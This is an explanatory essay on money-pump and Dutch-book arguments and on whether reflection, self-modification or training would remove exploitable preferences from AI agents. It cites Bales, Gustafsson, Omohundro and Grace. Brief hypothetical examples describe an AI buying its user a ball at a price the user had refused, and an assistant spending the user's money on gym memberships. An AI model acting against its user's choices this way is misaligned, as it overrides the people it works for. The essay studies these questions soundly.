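# Whether self-modification and training remove exploitable dispositions in AI agents when nobody exploits them

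## What an exploitable disposition is

An exploitable disposition is a tendency to make choices that, given some possible series of offers, would leave an agent worse off by its own standard than other choices it could have made. The textbook example is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each swap, so it can pay for three swaps and end up with what it started with. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether a capable AI agent would keep such a tendency. Some think the agent would notice the flaw and drop it or rewrite its own code, or that training for performance would already have removed it. Others reply that a weakness nobody exploits does the agent no harm, so nothing pushes the agent to lose it. The dispute matters in practice because some proposed safeguards, such as rules that forbid a kind of act whatever its results, may give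 an agent exploitable dispositions.

### Preferences and the four axioms

In this debate, a preference is a kind of disposition. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, takes "the agent prefers A to B" to mean that the agent would pick A if it had to choose between the two, even if it has no feelings about A and the choice never comes up. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, instead defines a preference as a disposition to mentally rank A above B when comparing them. He compares this to a calculator, which stores no list of sums but can work out any sum on demand. On either definition, an agent has preferences between an enormous number of pairs of options that it will never face.

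A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that the agent prefers A to B or is indifferent between them. The options can be gambles, and pA + (1−p)C is a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, is based on four axioms about such preferences. Each example below violates the axiom under discussion.

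- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Someone choosing between an apple and an orange may neither prefer one nor be indifferent. The sign of such a gap is that making the apple slightly worse does not settle the matter in favour of the orange.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, and where she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and likes three better. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.
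- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. Someone who likes two candy bars better than one, and one better than sudden death, may refuse to run any risk of death, however small, for the second bar.
- *Independence*: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut to a tenth.

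An agent whose preferences fit all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The idea generalises a familiar sum. A bet that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of £3, since half of 10 minus half of 4 is 3. Expected utility theory puts utilities (numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome) in place of pounds, and credences (the agent's own degrees of belief) in place of known chances:

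EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(s_a)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world s; Cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, and s_a is what happens if it does a in that state. The agent chooses as if it maximized this sum, but the mathematics doesn't imply that it carries out the calculation or has a utility function stored inside it. Writers on AI call an agent coherent when its choices fit the axioms.

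### A money pump at one cent a trade

The coffee drinker's preferences form a cycle, so a café owner who knows them can make money from her. Suppose he charges one cent for each swap and she starts with a one-lump cup.

| Round | She holds | He offers | Why she accepts | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one lump | three lumps | she prefers three to one | 1 cent |
| 2 | three lumps | two lumps | she prefers two to three | 2 cents |
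| 3 | two lumps | one lump | she prefers one to two | 3 cents |

After round 3 she has the cup she began with and three cents less. A hundred circuits would cost her three dollars. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, describes the same cycle with taxi rides. A passenger in Berkeley prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. She pays $50 for each ride and ends up back in Berkeley with $150 less.

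The pump works only if the drinker would pay a cent to satisfy each preference. Gustafsson therefore assumes that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y would also choose some slightly worse version of X over Y. Without this assumption, the drinker could avoid being exploited by never paying for anything.

Decision theorists call accepting all three offers a dominated strategy, which is a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. If she had refused every offer, she would have ended up with the same cup and three more cents. We can see the loss without deciding how much sugar is best, because the two outcomes differ only in money and she prefers more money to less.

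She can avoid this loss if she knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last. At round 3 she would pay to get back to one lump, so accepting at round 2 means ending with one lump and having paid three cents in total. She prefers to keep three lumps, so she would refuse at round 2. Accepting at round 1 therefore means ending with three lumps for a cent, which she prefers to her original cup, so she makes that one trade and stops.

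Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats the standard pump, but describes another in which foresight leads the agent to pay at the start. The café owner first offers to go away for one cent. If she declines, he offers to swap her one-lump cup for two lumps, free of charge. If she declines that too, he offers three lumps for her one. She reasons backwards again. At the last offer, she would take three lumps. At the middle offer, she is therefore choosing between two lumps and three, and would take two. At the start, she is therefore choosing between one lump less a cent and two lumps, so she pays the cent. She could have kept the same cup for free by refusing all three offers.

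### What the other violations expose an agent to

Preferences can violate transitivity without forming a cycle. A drinker who cares only about taste is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Gustafsson makes some of the options slightly worse, which breaks each tie and turns the pattern into a cycle, and then applies the same money pump.

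Arbital's article illustrates a violation of independence with a switch that decides which of two gambles the agent gets. Two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99. Setting A pays $1 million on 90 to 99, a 10% chance, and setting B pays $5 million on 91 to 99, a 9% chance. The switch starts at A, and the agent pays a cent to move it to B. If the tens die then comes up 9, the choice is between a sure $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays another cent to move the switch back. If the tens die shows anything else, the agent wins nothing at either setting and has still paid the first cent. The agent would have done better on every roll by leaving the switch at A.

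Gustafsson also constructs a money pump for incomplete preferences. It requires more premises than the one for cyclic preferences, and there is dispute over whether it would work on an AI agent.

Continuity is the exception. Take an agent with A ≻ B ≻ C that would choose B over any gamble between A and C, however good the odds of A. Let A⁻ be A less one penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A⁻ to B. If its preferences are transitive, it also prefers A⁻ to every such gamble. It will pay the penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. The agent gets something for its penny, the removal of a real chance of C, though the trade may look foolish. Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument". Bales, following him, calls it quasi-exploitation and concludes that nobody has a sure-loss argument for continuity. Bales also doesn't find it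 obvious that an adversary could profit. A stranger might promise an outcome for £100 to an agent that values it infinitely, but the agent would have to ask whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 would serve the same end better elsewhere.

So even if every pump in the literature works, an agent that avoids all of them has no need to satisfy the fourth axiom.

### Disposition, opportunity and incurred loss

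Money-pump arguments show that some possible series of offers would ruin an agent with certain preferences. That possibility alone does not show that the agent is losing anything, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from inferring that it does.

The coffee drinker at home with one cup and nobody to trade with still has her disposition, because she would go round the circle if someone led her. She has no opportunity for loss, so her incurred loss, the loss she actually suffers, is zero. Suppose a neighbour then offers her three lumps in exchange for her one lump and a cent. She accepts, the neighbour leaves, and she is better off by her own standard. She incurs a loss only if further offers follow.

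The AI researcher Steve Omohundro uses closely related terms for a loss and a disposition in his lecture, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defines a system as exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit according to its own values, which describes an incurred loss. He also claims that agents that do not maximise expected utility are vulnerable to being exploited, which describes a disposition.

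The difference does not matter for Gustafsson's purposes, because his subject is rationality. He holds that whether someone is rational cannot depend on the situation she happens to land in, so neither her chance of meeting a money pump nor the size of the payment is relevant. Anyone who wants to predict what an AI system will be like has to consider both. A one-in-a-million chance of losing three cents has an expected cost of three millionths of a cent, and it is hard to see what would remove a disposition that costs so little. But Gustafsson shows how to extend the pump with the upfront fee until the victim pays over $1,000,000, provided her preferences survive small changes in money. The same one-in-a-million chance then has an expected cost of over a dollar, so a low chance of exploitation does not by itself make the expected cost negligible.

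An exploiter here is another agent that knows of the disposition, can make the right offers and gains by making them. Bales points out that these conditions are demanding. If a preference cycle includes a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can run the money pump. He also observes that this is a narrow notion of exploitability. Fraudsters give their victims false information, and employers and states use economic power or threats. These methods work even on an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

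### Reflection, self-modification and training

Reflection is the agent's own examination of how it chooses. It can follow a loss, as in Arbital's article, where an agent that has paid its two cents or its $150 recognises that it is wasting money and tries to do things differently. But a sufficiently advanced agent could also learn the theorems about coherence, as people have, and notice that its own preferences are circular and could lose it money before anyone has exploited them. It might still see no reason to change, since it would be judging its preferences by those same preferences.

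An agent self-modifies by rewriting its code or by building a successor with different preferences. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture drawn from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Omohundro (2008) added that such systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. But an agent might discover a circle in its preferences and lack the means to remove it, or have the means and judge the edit not worth making. Bales reports the usual argument for expecting the edit, which is that an AI is code and code is easier to change than a brain, but finds it unclear whether such editing will happen.

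In training, developers change the system from outside. They run it on tasks, score the results and adjust it to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The system need not understand coherence or know that it has preferences. The adjustments depend on the measured score, which may not track what the agent would call a loss and reflects only what happened in the episodes the developers ran. If no episode contained a café owner, the agent's circular preferences did not lower its score. Selection among finished systems, in which developers keep the more capable ones and abandon the rest, works in a similar way.

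### The argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation

Bales examines the argument that connects these ideas, as applied to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least roughly as capable as people across cognitive tasks. The first premise is that an agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to a series of trades that guarantees a loss. The second is that artificial general intelligence will not be exploitable in this way, because exploitability makes a system less competent, while developers and AI systems themselves will put great effort into competence and the market will select for it. If both premises hold, such a system satisfies the axioms and behaves as if it maximised expected utility.

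The gap at continuity already undermines the first premise as it stands. Bales also doubts that the conclusion would help much with prediction, because any behaviour can count as maximising something if utilities and credences are left open. For example, a passenger who pays $150 to ride in circles has lost nothing if she enjoys the ride. But the argument can survive in a weaker form with fewer axioms, and it would still imply that capable systems stop paying to ride in circles or flip switches.

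In Arbital's version of the second premise, sufficiently strong and general optimisation removes behaviour when some easily computed alternative dominates it. The process need not target irrationality as such; it is enough that particular cases have "produced clear, qualitative losses". The pressure therefore comes from losses the agent has already incurred, but the conclusion is about dispositions, which may never have caused any. The article allows for harmless incoherence, but by this it means patterns that would not harm the agent even if someone tried to exploit them. That exception does not cover the coffee drinker at home, who would lose if the offers came. A second exception fits her better: a process might produce a highly capable agent and yet overlook some particular incoherence. Even then, the article adds, the agent's own optimisation must tolerate the flaw, or the agent will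 modify itself to remove it.

Bales disagrees about the unexploited case and holds that an agent gains nothing from being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation. He still expects some pressure towards coherence, strongest in situations that a system is likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk.

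## How an agent can lose when nobody is exploiting it

According to Bales, an agent is actually exploited only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and is able to. If, for illustration, each condition has a one-in-ten chance of holding given the ones before it, all three hold one time in a thousand, and a money pump that would take $10 has an expected cost of one cent. Bales leaves open whether exploitation is more likely for AI systems than for people, since an adversary who obtained a system's source code might find some kinds of exploitation easier.

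But Bales concedes in a footnote that an agent can also lose without an exploiter, because external events may happen to present a series of choices that leaves it worse off. He thinks this justifies immunity only to the series that are likely to arise naturally. The prospect of adversaries might seem to justify removing every weakness, since an adversary could target any of them, but ordinary events give a reason to remove only the weaknesses they tend to expose. How much he has conceded depends on how often ordinary events produce such a harmful series.

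### Waste in a hospital budget

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thinks agents constantly lose without anyone exploiting them. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he treats the penny in a money pump as a stand-in for anything the agent could have used elsewhere, such as time. For example, someone who spends an afternoon swapping slices of pizza, only to end up with the slice they started with, has lost the afternoon without anyone else gaining it.

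His main example is a hospital administrator named Robert, whom he takes from a psychology experiment of 2000. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver for a five-year-old or on other hospital needs, and most of the subjects were angry with him for even considering the question. Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and supposes that he cares only about how many lives he saves. Three of the options on his list are these:

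| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nurses in hygiene | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | $33,333 |
| A liver for one child | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose Robert buys the liver and turns down the other two. The same million dollars would have paid for the training and nine dialysis machines, with $90,000 left over. If each additional machine would save another three people, that would have saved 127 lives instead of one. Robert's choice leads to 126 more deaths, even though nobody tricked him or profited from him.

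His choices also fit no single price for a life. Buying the liver makes sense only if he values a life at $1 million or more, but refusing a machine makes sense only if he values one at less than $33,333. Yudkowsky claims that, in general, someone whose choices fit no single price could save more people with the same money. Someone who is already saving as many people as he can chooses as if he had a price, though he may never have thought of one and might find the idea repugnant.

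The claim is only approximate. If Robert accepts everything under $500,000 a life and refuses everything over $600,000, and no option on the list falls in between, then cutoffs of $510,000 and $590,000 describe him equally well. Large purchases also complicate the claim. With $4 million left, Robert cannot buy an option that saves 15 people for $5 million, so he may reasonably choose one that saves 8 people for $4 million, even though it costs more per life.

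Robert might also care about more than the number of lives. If he values a child's life more than an old person's, saving fewer people doesn't prove that he wasted lives. Arbital gives an example of a loss that doesn't depend on such values. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 1 orange and only 5 apples. This is a loss however much she likes oranges, because she gave four apples for each orange she got and then traded two oranges away for fewer apples than that. Robert can weigh children against old people however he likes, but if his rate varies from one decision to the next, he will fail to save somebody he could have saved without sacrificing anyone else.

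Robert's case shows better than the coffee drinker's cycle how an agent can lose without an exploiter. The coffee drinker loses only if she gets a particular series of offers. Robert's options all compete for the same money, so whenever he buys one thing, he implicitly trades it against everything else on the list. An agent that divides one stock of money, time or computing power among many uses makes trades like this constantly.

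Still, the waste comes only from options Robert really had. If nobody had been selling dialysis machines and the nurses had already had their training, buying the liver would not have meant fewer lives saved. Robert might still have been disposed to refuse a machine at $100,000, but that disposition would have done no harm. So Bales's opponents can use the hospital example to point to a wide class of real losses, but it does not cover the case he cares about, in which the agent never faces a situation where the disposition would cause a loss.

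### A thousand rounds of offers

An invented example shows in figures how much the situation matters. An agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It holds one of the three items and pays one cent for any swap to an item it prefers. For 1,000 rounds, it responds to each offer without planning ahead.

An exploiter who knows the cycle offers the right item every time. The agent accepts 1,000 swaps and pays $10.

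Now remove the exploiter and let chance pick one of the other two items in each round. Whatever the agent holds, it prefers exactly one of the other two, so it accepts about half the offers and pays about $5. Over 1,000 rounds luck makes little difference: the bill falls between $4.69 and $5.31 about 95% of the time. In general, with N rounds, a chance q of an offer in each round and a fee c, the expected bill is

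N × q × ½ × c

If offers come in only 1% of rounds, that is about 5 cents.

An agent with the same cyclic preferences as before loses nothing when its choices are one-off. Suppose that in each round it picks one of two free items, uses it up, and starts the next round with nothing. It gets the item it prefers of the two every time, and it never has a swap to pay for.

| Circumstances | Swaps by the cyclic agent | It pays | Most that an agent ranking A over B over C would pay |
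|---|---|---|---|
| An exploiter picks each offer | 1,000 | $10 | 2 cents |
| A random offer every round | about 500 | about $5 | 2 cents |
| A random offer in 1% of rounds | about 5 | about 5 cents | 2 cents |
| One-off choices | 0 | nothing | nothing |

The last column is for an agent with a transitive ranking. If it starts with C, it may pay for B and then for A, and then it refuses every offer. It pays at most two cents, and each cent buys an improvement that it keeps. The cyclic agent always moves in the same direction around the cycle, even when the offers are random, so after 999 swaps it has its original item and $9.99 less. Its losses have no upper limit, since doubling the number of rounds doubles the expected loss.

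The exploiter's knowledge only doubles the loss because there are only three items, so this result is weaker evidence against Bales than it looks. If the cycle is at the bottom of a list of 100 items, with the other 97 above it in an ordinary ranking, about 98% of random offers take the agent straight out of the cycle. It reaches the top in about five swaps, each one an improvement. An exploiter who offers only the bottom three items still collects his $10. If the cycle is at the top of the list instead, random offers lead the agent into it and keep it there, but only one offer in 99 is the item it wants next, so a thousand rounds cost it about ten cents.

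Bales's distinction therefore holds up, because an exploiter can search for weaknesses that an agent wouldn't run into by chance. But losses without an exploiter can still be larger than the expected loss to one. The one-in-a-thousand exploiter imagined earlier had an expected cost of one cent, while random offers in 1% of rounds cost five cents.

The example also shows that ordinary events can cause this loss only if the agent carries something over from one choice to the next, changing it uses up resources, and the same options keep coming back. A scheduling program that kept moving a job between three time slots, using a little computing power on each move, would meet these conditions without any adversary, but a program that scheduled each job once would not. Whether training would remove the cycle depends largely on how often these conditions arise during training.

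### Whose standard makes it a loss

All these figures assume that the agent cares about the items and the money but not about the swaps themselves. If it enjoys swapping, it got the enjoyment of a thousand swaps for its $10.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that this freedom lets any behaviour count as maximising something. We can always write a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A creature that twitches on the floor then maximises its utility perfectly by twitching exactly as it does. Bales gets a similar result by attaching a time to each item. Someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, then a carrot, then an apple again may prefer each new item to the old one at the time of that swap, in which case she gets what she wants each time.

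In *Coherence Arguments Imply a Force for Goal-Directed Behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021), Katja Grace takes up Shah's point and grants that the same outward behavior can be a loss for one agent and no loss for another. Her example is a traveler who pays an airline to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The airline could claim to have exploited her, since she paid two fares and ended up where she started, but she wanted a few days in Paris.

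Grace denies that this excuses every agent. She thinks what matters is which preferences the agent actually has, not which ones an observer could invent to justify its behaviour. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second to move eventually. She also imagines an assistant program that wants its user to have a gym membership, a better membership, and money, but weighs these differently from one comparison to the next. If the program ends up giving money away for nothing, it has failed by its own standard, even though somebody could describe it as enjoying the negotiation. Shah replied that he had meant something different from the claim Grace was attacking. Either way, the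 triviality point is a reason to be careful about inferring preferences from a single stretch of behaviour.

Grace admits that it isn't obvious what inside a creature would count as a preference. If preferences are dispositions to choose, as Bales treats them, there may be no inner fact that distinguishes the traveller from the trader going in circles. But their other choices can distinguish them. The traveller knew she could stay at home and keep both fares, and she still went. If the cyclic agent, at the start, would rather keep its item and its $9.99 than have the same item back after 999 swaps and no money, then the circuits are a loss by its own standard. Someone could write a utility function that fits this choice too, but it would only list everything the agent does and wouldn't help predict what it will do next. To avoid this, Bales requires independent grounds for the utility function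 we attribute to a system.

Whether an agent has done badly sometimes depends on someone else's preferences. In another of AI Impacts' examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be entirely consistent, valuing red balls more on Tuesdays. But you and the AI together have done worse than you could have, and you now have a reason to alter it. A developer may therefore remove a pattern that does not harm the system by its own standards, or leave alone one that harms it greatly.

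### The missing bookmaker

Philosophers have had a version of this dispute about beliefs. Suppose a woman is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it will not. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents to her, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Only one will pay, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and have proved that anyone who bets at odds that violate the laws of probability is vulnerable to one. Many have concluded that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey those laws.

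Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a disunified mind*, groups arguments about beliefs with arguments about preferences. In both, someone who violates a supposed rule of rationality could face a decision problem in which she acts to her own guaranteed disadvantage, and the bookmaker who exploits her needs to know no more than she does. The obvious objection is that she may never meet such a bookmaker.

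Susan Vineberg's *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, develops the complaint in several ways. The woman may know how to avoid clever bookmakers, or she may simply refuse to bet. Real people don't have to accept every bet they consider fair. A man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might take either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both. The bookmaker could also trade in the wrong direction. If he buys the two rain tickets from her at 60 cents each, she collects $1.20, pays out $1, and is certain to gain. Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book. He shows how to restate the original argument so that the possibility of a sure gain doesn't cancel the possibility of a sure loss, but someone with inconsistent beliefs might still meet the generous bookmaker first.

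Even a person who has to bet against an expert opponent need not change her beliefs to protect herself. Vineberg's entry considers someone who must quote odds on a mathematical claim, knowing only that it is either necessarily true or necessarily false. Any figure between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss, so she may do better to quote 0 or 1 and hope she has picked the right one. Her evidence could still support being only half confident in the claim.

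An agent can't easily avoid betting, however. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an essay posted to an online forum, suggests treating every decision as a forced choice among bets from an imaginary bookmaker, who takes no commission and pays out in whatever the agent values. Leaving home without an umbrella, for example, is a bet on the weather. Suppose the woman with the two 60% beliefs passes one stall selling umbrellas and another selling sunglasses, at 55 cents each, and neither stallholder knows what she believes. An umbrella is worth $1 to her if it rains and nothing otherwise, and sunglasses are worth $1 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise. She buys both and loses 10 cents whatever the weather.

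This is the random-offer case again, with the same limit. The imaginary bookmaker sets his prices without regard to her weaknesses. If the stalls charge 65 cents, she buys nothing, and if there is only one stall, she never buys on the basis of both beliefs.

Most defenders of Dutch book arguments say instead that the arguments were never about money. Brian Skyrms, who finds the idea in Frank Ramsey's work of the 1920s, reads the sure loss as a dramatic way of exposing a flaw that is already there. Someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability will judge the same bet differently depending on how it is described. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls this giving of two conflicting evaluations to one option a divided mind. The woman in the example values a guaranteed dollar at $1 when it comes as a banknote and at $1.20 when it comes as a pair of rain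 tickets.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, agrees that no clever bookmakers know his beliefs and can force him to bet, but he wants to make the argument depend less on practical concerns than Skyrms and Armendt do. He locates the flaw in the beliefs themselves rather than in how people value bets. A creature with beliefs but no preferences would not value bets, yet it would surely be making a mistake if it thought rain more likely than rain or snow. Christensen argues that a degree of belief supports certain odds as fair, other things being equal, whether or not its owner would ever bet. If betting at the odds a set of beliefs supports would guarantee a loss, something is wrong with those beliefs.

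In her entry, Vineberg doubts that he has removed preferences altogether, since beliefs alone don't make any bet attractive. She accepts that the argument establishes a defect, given idealising assumptions about how beliefs guide the evaluation of options.

Even if incoherence is a defect, it gives us little help in predicting what an agent will be like. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, explains that whether someone is coherent depends only on her degrees of belief, however the rest of the world varies. That is why the reply still holds when there are no bookmakers. But markets and training processes respond to what happens in the rest of the world. Suppose the woman who is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain has a neighbour whose figures are 60% and 40%. If their only decision is whether to carry an umbrella, and that depends on how likely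 they think rain is, they will act alike and get equally wet, so nobody who rewards them for results could tell them apart.

Someone who examined her own beliefs could still notice that the two figures clashed and want to fix them. Not everyone would, and fixing them takes effort that she could spend on something else. Vineberg's entry says it is hard to see why rationality should require people even to try to remove such inconsistencies, and calls the attempt "both hopeless and counterproductive" for most of them.

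## Whether an agent that examines itself would remove the disposition

Vineberg doubts that people should even try to remove every inconsistency in their beliefs. Steve Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to try, and to start before anyone has taken advantage of it. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. Natural selection removes such a tendency only in situations that actually occur. But a self-improving system, by which he means one that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to do better, "will proactively consider all possibilities" and has an incentive to remove any vulnerability to loss that it discovers.

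In the 2008 lecture published by Self-Aware Systems, he extended the contrast to markets, where competitors put pressure only on the flaws they are currently exploiting. He added that a self-improving AI has an incentive to eliminate every flaw "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

Economists had usually derived expected utility theory from axioms that they asked the reader to accept. Omohundro thought it hard to argue that an AI that had evolved in some complicated way would obey any particular axioms. He argued instead that almost any goal requires space, time, matter or energy, and that an agent can waste these by violating the axioms. Its own goals therefore give it a reason to start obeying them, whether it began as a neural network or a theorem prover.

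For this argument to reach a disposition that nobody is exploiting, five things have to be true:

1. The agent models its own dispositions well enough to find the exploitable one.
2. It expects the disposition to cause losses.
3. It counts these as losses by a standard that it holds now.
4. The repair costs less than the loss it expects.
5. The repair deletes the disposition and does not merely block the loss.

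AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives four similar conditions. The agent must be able to detect the problem, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make it a priority, the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to change its preferences. The page concludes that agents generally have an incentive to become coherent, but that it may often be too weak to matter. The fifth premise is included because an agent might avoid the loss while keeping the preference.

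### Finding the flaw

Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, says a self-improving system would have formal models of its program, the logic it reasons in and the hardware it runs on. It would also watch itself run and would reason about possible changes. No such system existed at the time, but he knew of at least five groups trying to build one.

How hard the search would be depends on what the agent can observe about itself. If it can only test one choice at a time, checking 1,000 options for cycles may take 499,500 comparisons, one for each pair. A million options may take about 500 billion, and there is no limit to the number of gambles it could make out of them. An agent that understood why it chose as it did could skip most of this work. The coffee drinker's cycle comes from her simple rule of taking less sugar unless she can taste the difference. Once she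 knows this, she can predict cycles among cups that nobody has offered her. An agent with this kind of insight could find a flaw before it lost anything.

Omohundro's experience with software suggests that such insight can be hard to gain. In the Stanford talk, he recalls about 30 lines of parallel code that fifteen researchers and graduate students examined over some six months before anyone found the error. The code failed only after a very obscure sequence of events. He concludes that people should not be the ones to decide whether code is correct, and a machine might well have found the error sooner. But an exploitable disposition is also a flaw that appears only after a particular sequence of events, and if nobody has exploited it, that sequence has never happened.

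Bales suspects that greater intelligence could make the search harder, because a more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions and form preferences based on them. A drinker who distinguishes only sweet coffee from unsweetened has just two options, so their preferences cannot form a cycle. A drinker who also cares about the roast, the temperature and the cup has many more preferences that could conflict, and more trouble recognising when they do.

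It is also unclear what a language model would find if it examined itself. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies in models' stated preferences and finds that the answers depend on the wording of the question and the choice of model. A model that questioned itself might reach a different conclusion each time it rephrased the question.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that an apparent cycle can come from several consistent rankings within one model. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A and a third from C, A, B. Over many questions, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These totals form a cycle, although each answer came from a consistent ranking. Omohundro (2008) similarly said that irrationality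 in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational. The model could still waste money by paying to swap back and forth as its ranking changed. But if it examined each ranking separately, it would find no inconsistency, and to repair itself it would have to choose among them.

### Whether a loss is a reason to reform

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that if the agent does find its cycle and sees that it could lose money, it has a reason to change. In her example, an assistant program weighs money and gym membership inconsistently. It buys its user a membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evenings only, when an ordinary membership costs $5. The program is giving away at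 least a dollar a week, and its own preference for money gives it a reason to stop.

Grace thinks incoherence creates a force towards coherence, which can act through the agent's own reforms, through the people or selection processes that shape the agent, or through competition with more coherent agents. She claims only that this force makes coherence more likely. She also expects a reformed agent to resemble its old self. For example, an agent that was indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a new wish to ride a dolphin.

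The gym program is already losing money, so it would gain at least a dollar a week by modifying itself. If a program with the same inconsistent weights had never dealt with a gym, its only reason to do so would be the risk of such a loss.

Grace leaves open whether an incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards. The coffee drinker spent three cents on three swaps that left her where she started, though she wanted each swap. She could conclude that something was wrong with the swaps because they wasted money, or that the money was well spent because it bought swaps she wanted. AI Impacts also mentions the second possibility, that an agent might infer that losing money is good because it amounts to a set of exchanges that are each good.

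Grace has also asked why such an agent should become more coherent rather than less. She imagines one that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It would buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1. Through a chain of such trades it could gain or lose any amount while remaining indifferent at every step, so it seems to value all amounts equally. It can then see becoming more coherent as an improvement, but it can see becoming less coherent as one too. Grace has the impression that people do become more coherent over time, but she would like an explanation of why an alien mind should do the same.

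This symmetry depends on the agent inferring that the whole series of swaps is good because each swap is good. That inference assumes transitivity, which means that a chain of preferences adds up to a preference between the two ends. The agent need not make the inference, since transitivity is the axiom it violates. If the coffee drinker compares the two ends directly, she prefers her cup with three more cents to the same cup without them. So she has a reason to avoid going round the circle and no matching reason to go round more often. But that reason doesn't determine which of her three preferences she should give up.

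People often settle conflicts between their preferences by asking which preferences they would like to have. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how people ask themselves whether they have the right values, and sometimes try to change even their feelings. A coffee drinker, for example, might decide she wants to cut down on sugar and drop her preference for three lumps over one. But an AI agent may have no preferences about its preferences, or may have ones its developers would not welcome.

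Not everyone who could improve themselves wants to. Omohundro points to the many techniques people have invented for changing how they think, such as cognitive behavioural therapy and hypnosis. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his argument, replies that if people who want to improve themselves are evidence for it, those who don't are evidence against it. Alternatively, his idea of self-improvement may be too narrow.

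### When a repair is worth its price

An agent that does treat the expected loss as a reason to change will still make the repair only if

p × L > K

Here p is the chance of meeting the losing series of offers, L is the size of the loss and K is the cost of the repair. Omohundro accepts a condition of this kind. He told his Stanford audience that an agent's decisions about its own program are economic decisions like any other. An agent can think about how to think, but at some point it does better to act.

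An agent has more reason to repair the disposition the longer it will run. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, points out that a system uses resources once to become more efficient and then benefits for as long as it runs. If random offers cost a cyclic agent 5 cents in every 1,000 rounds, a $1 repair would pay for itself after 20,000 rounds. Greater resources may also make repair more likely, since an agent with more computing power can search for longer and an agent with more money has more to lose. Omohundro therefore expects systems to become more rational as they acquire resources.

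But if the agent knows that the losing series will never come, p is zero and the repair isn't worth even a cent. Omohundro similarly says that a system has no use for the memory of an experience that will never recur, because a memory is only useful for making better decisions in future. Repairing an exploitable disposition has the same purpose, and if the series never comes, the repair improves no decisions. In practice an agent can seldom be certain that p is zero, so the hard cases are the ones where p is tiny.

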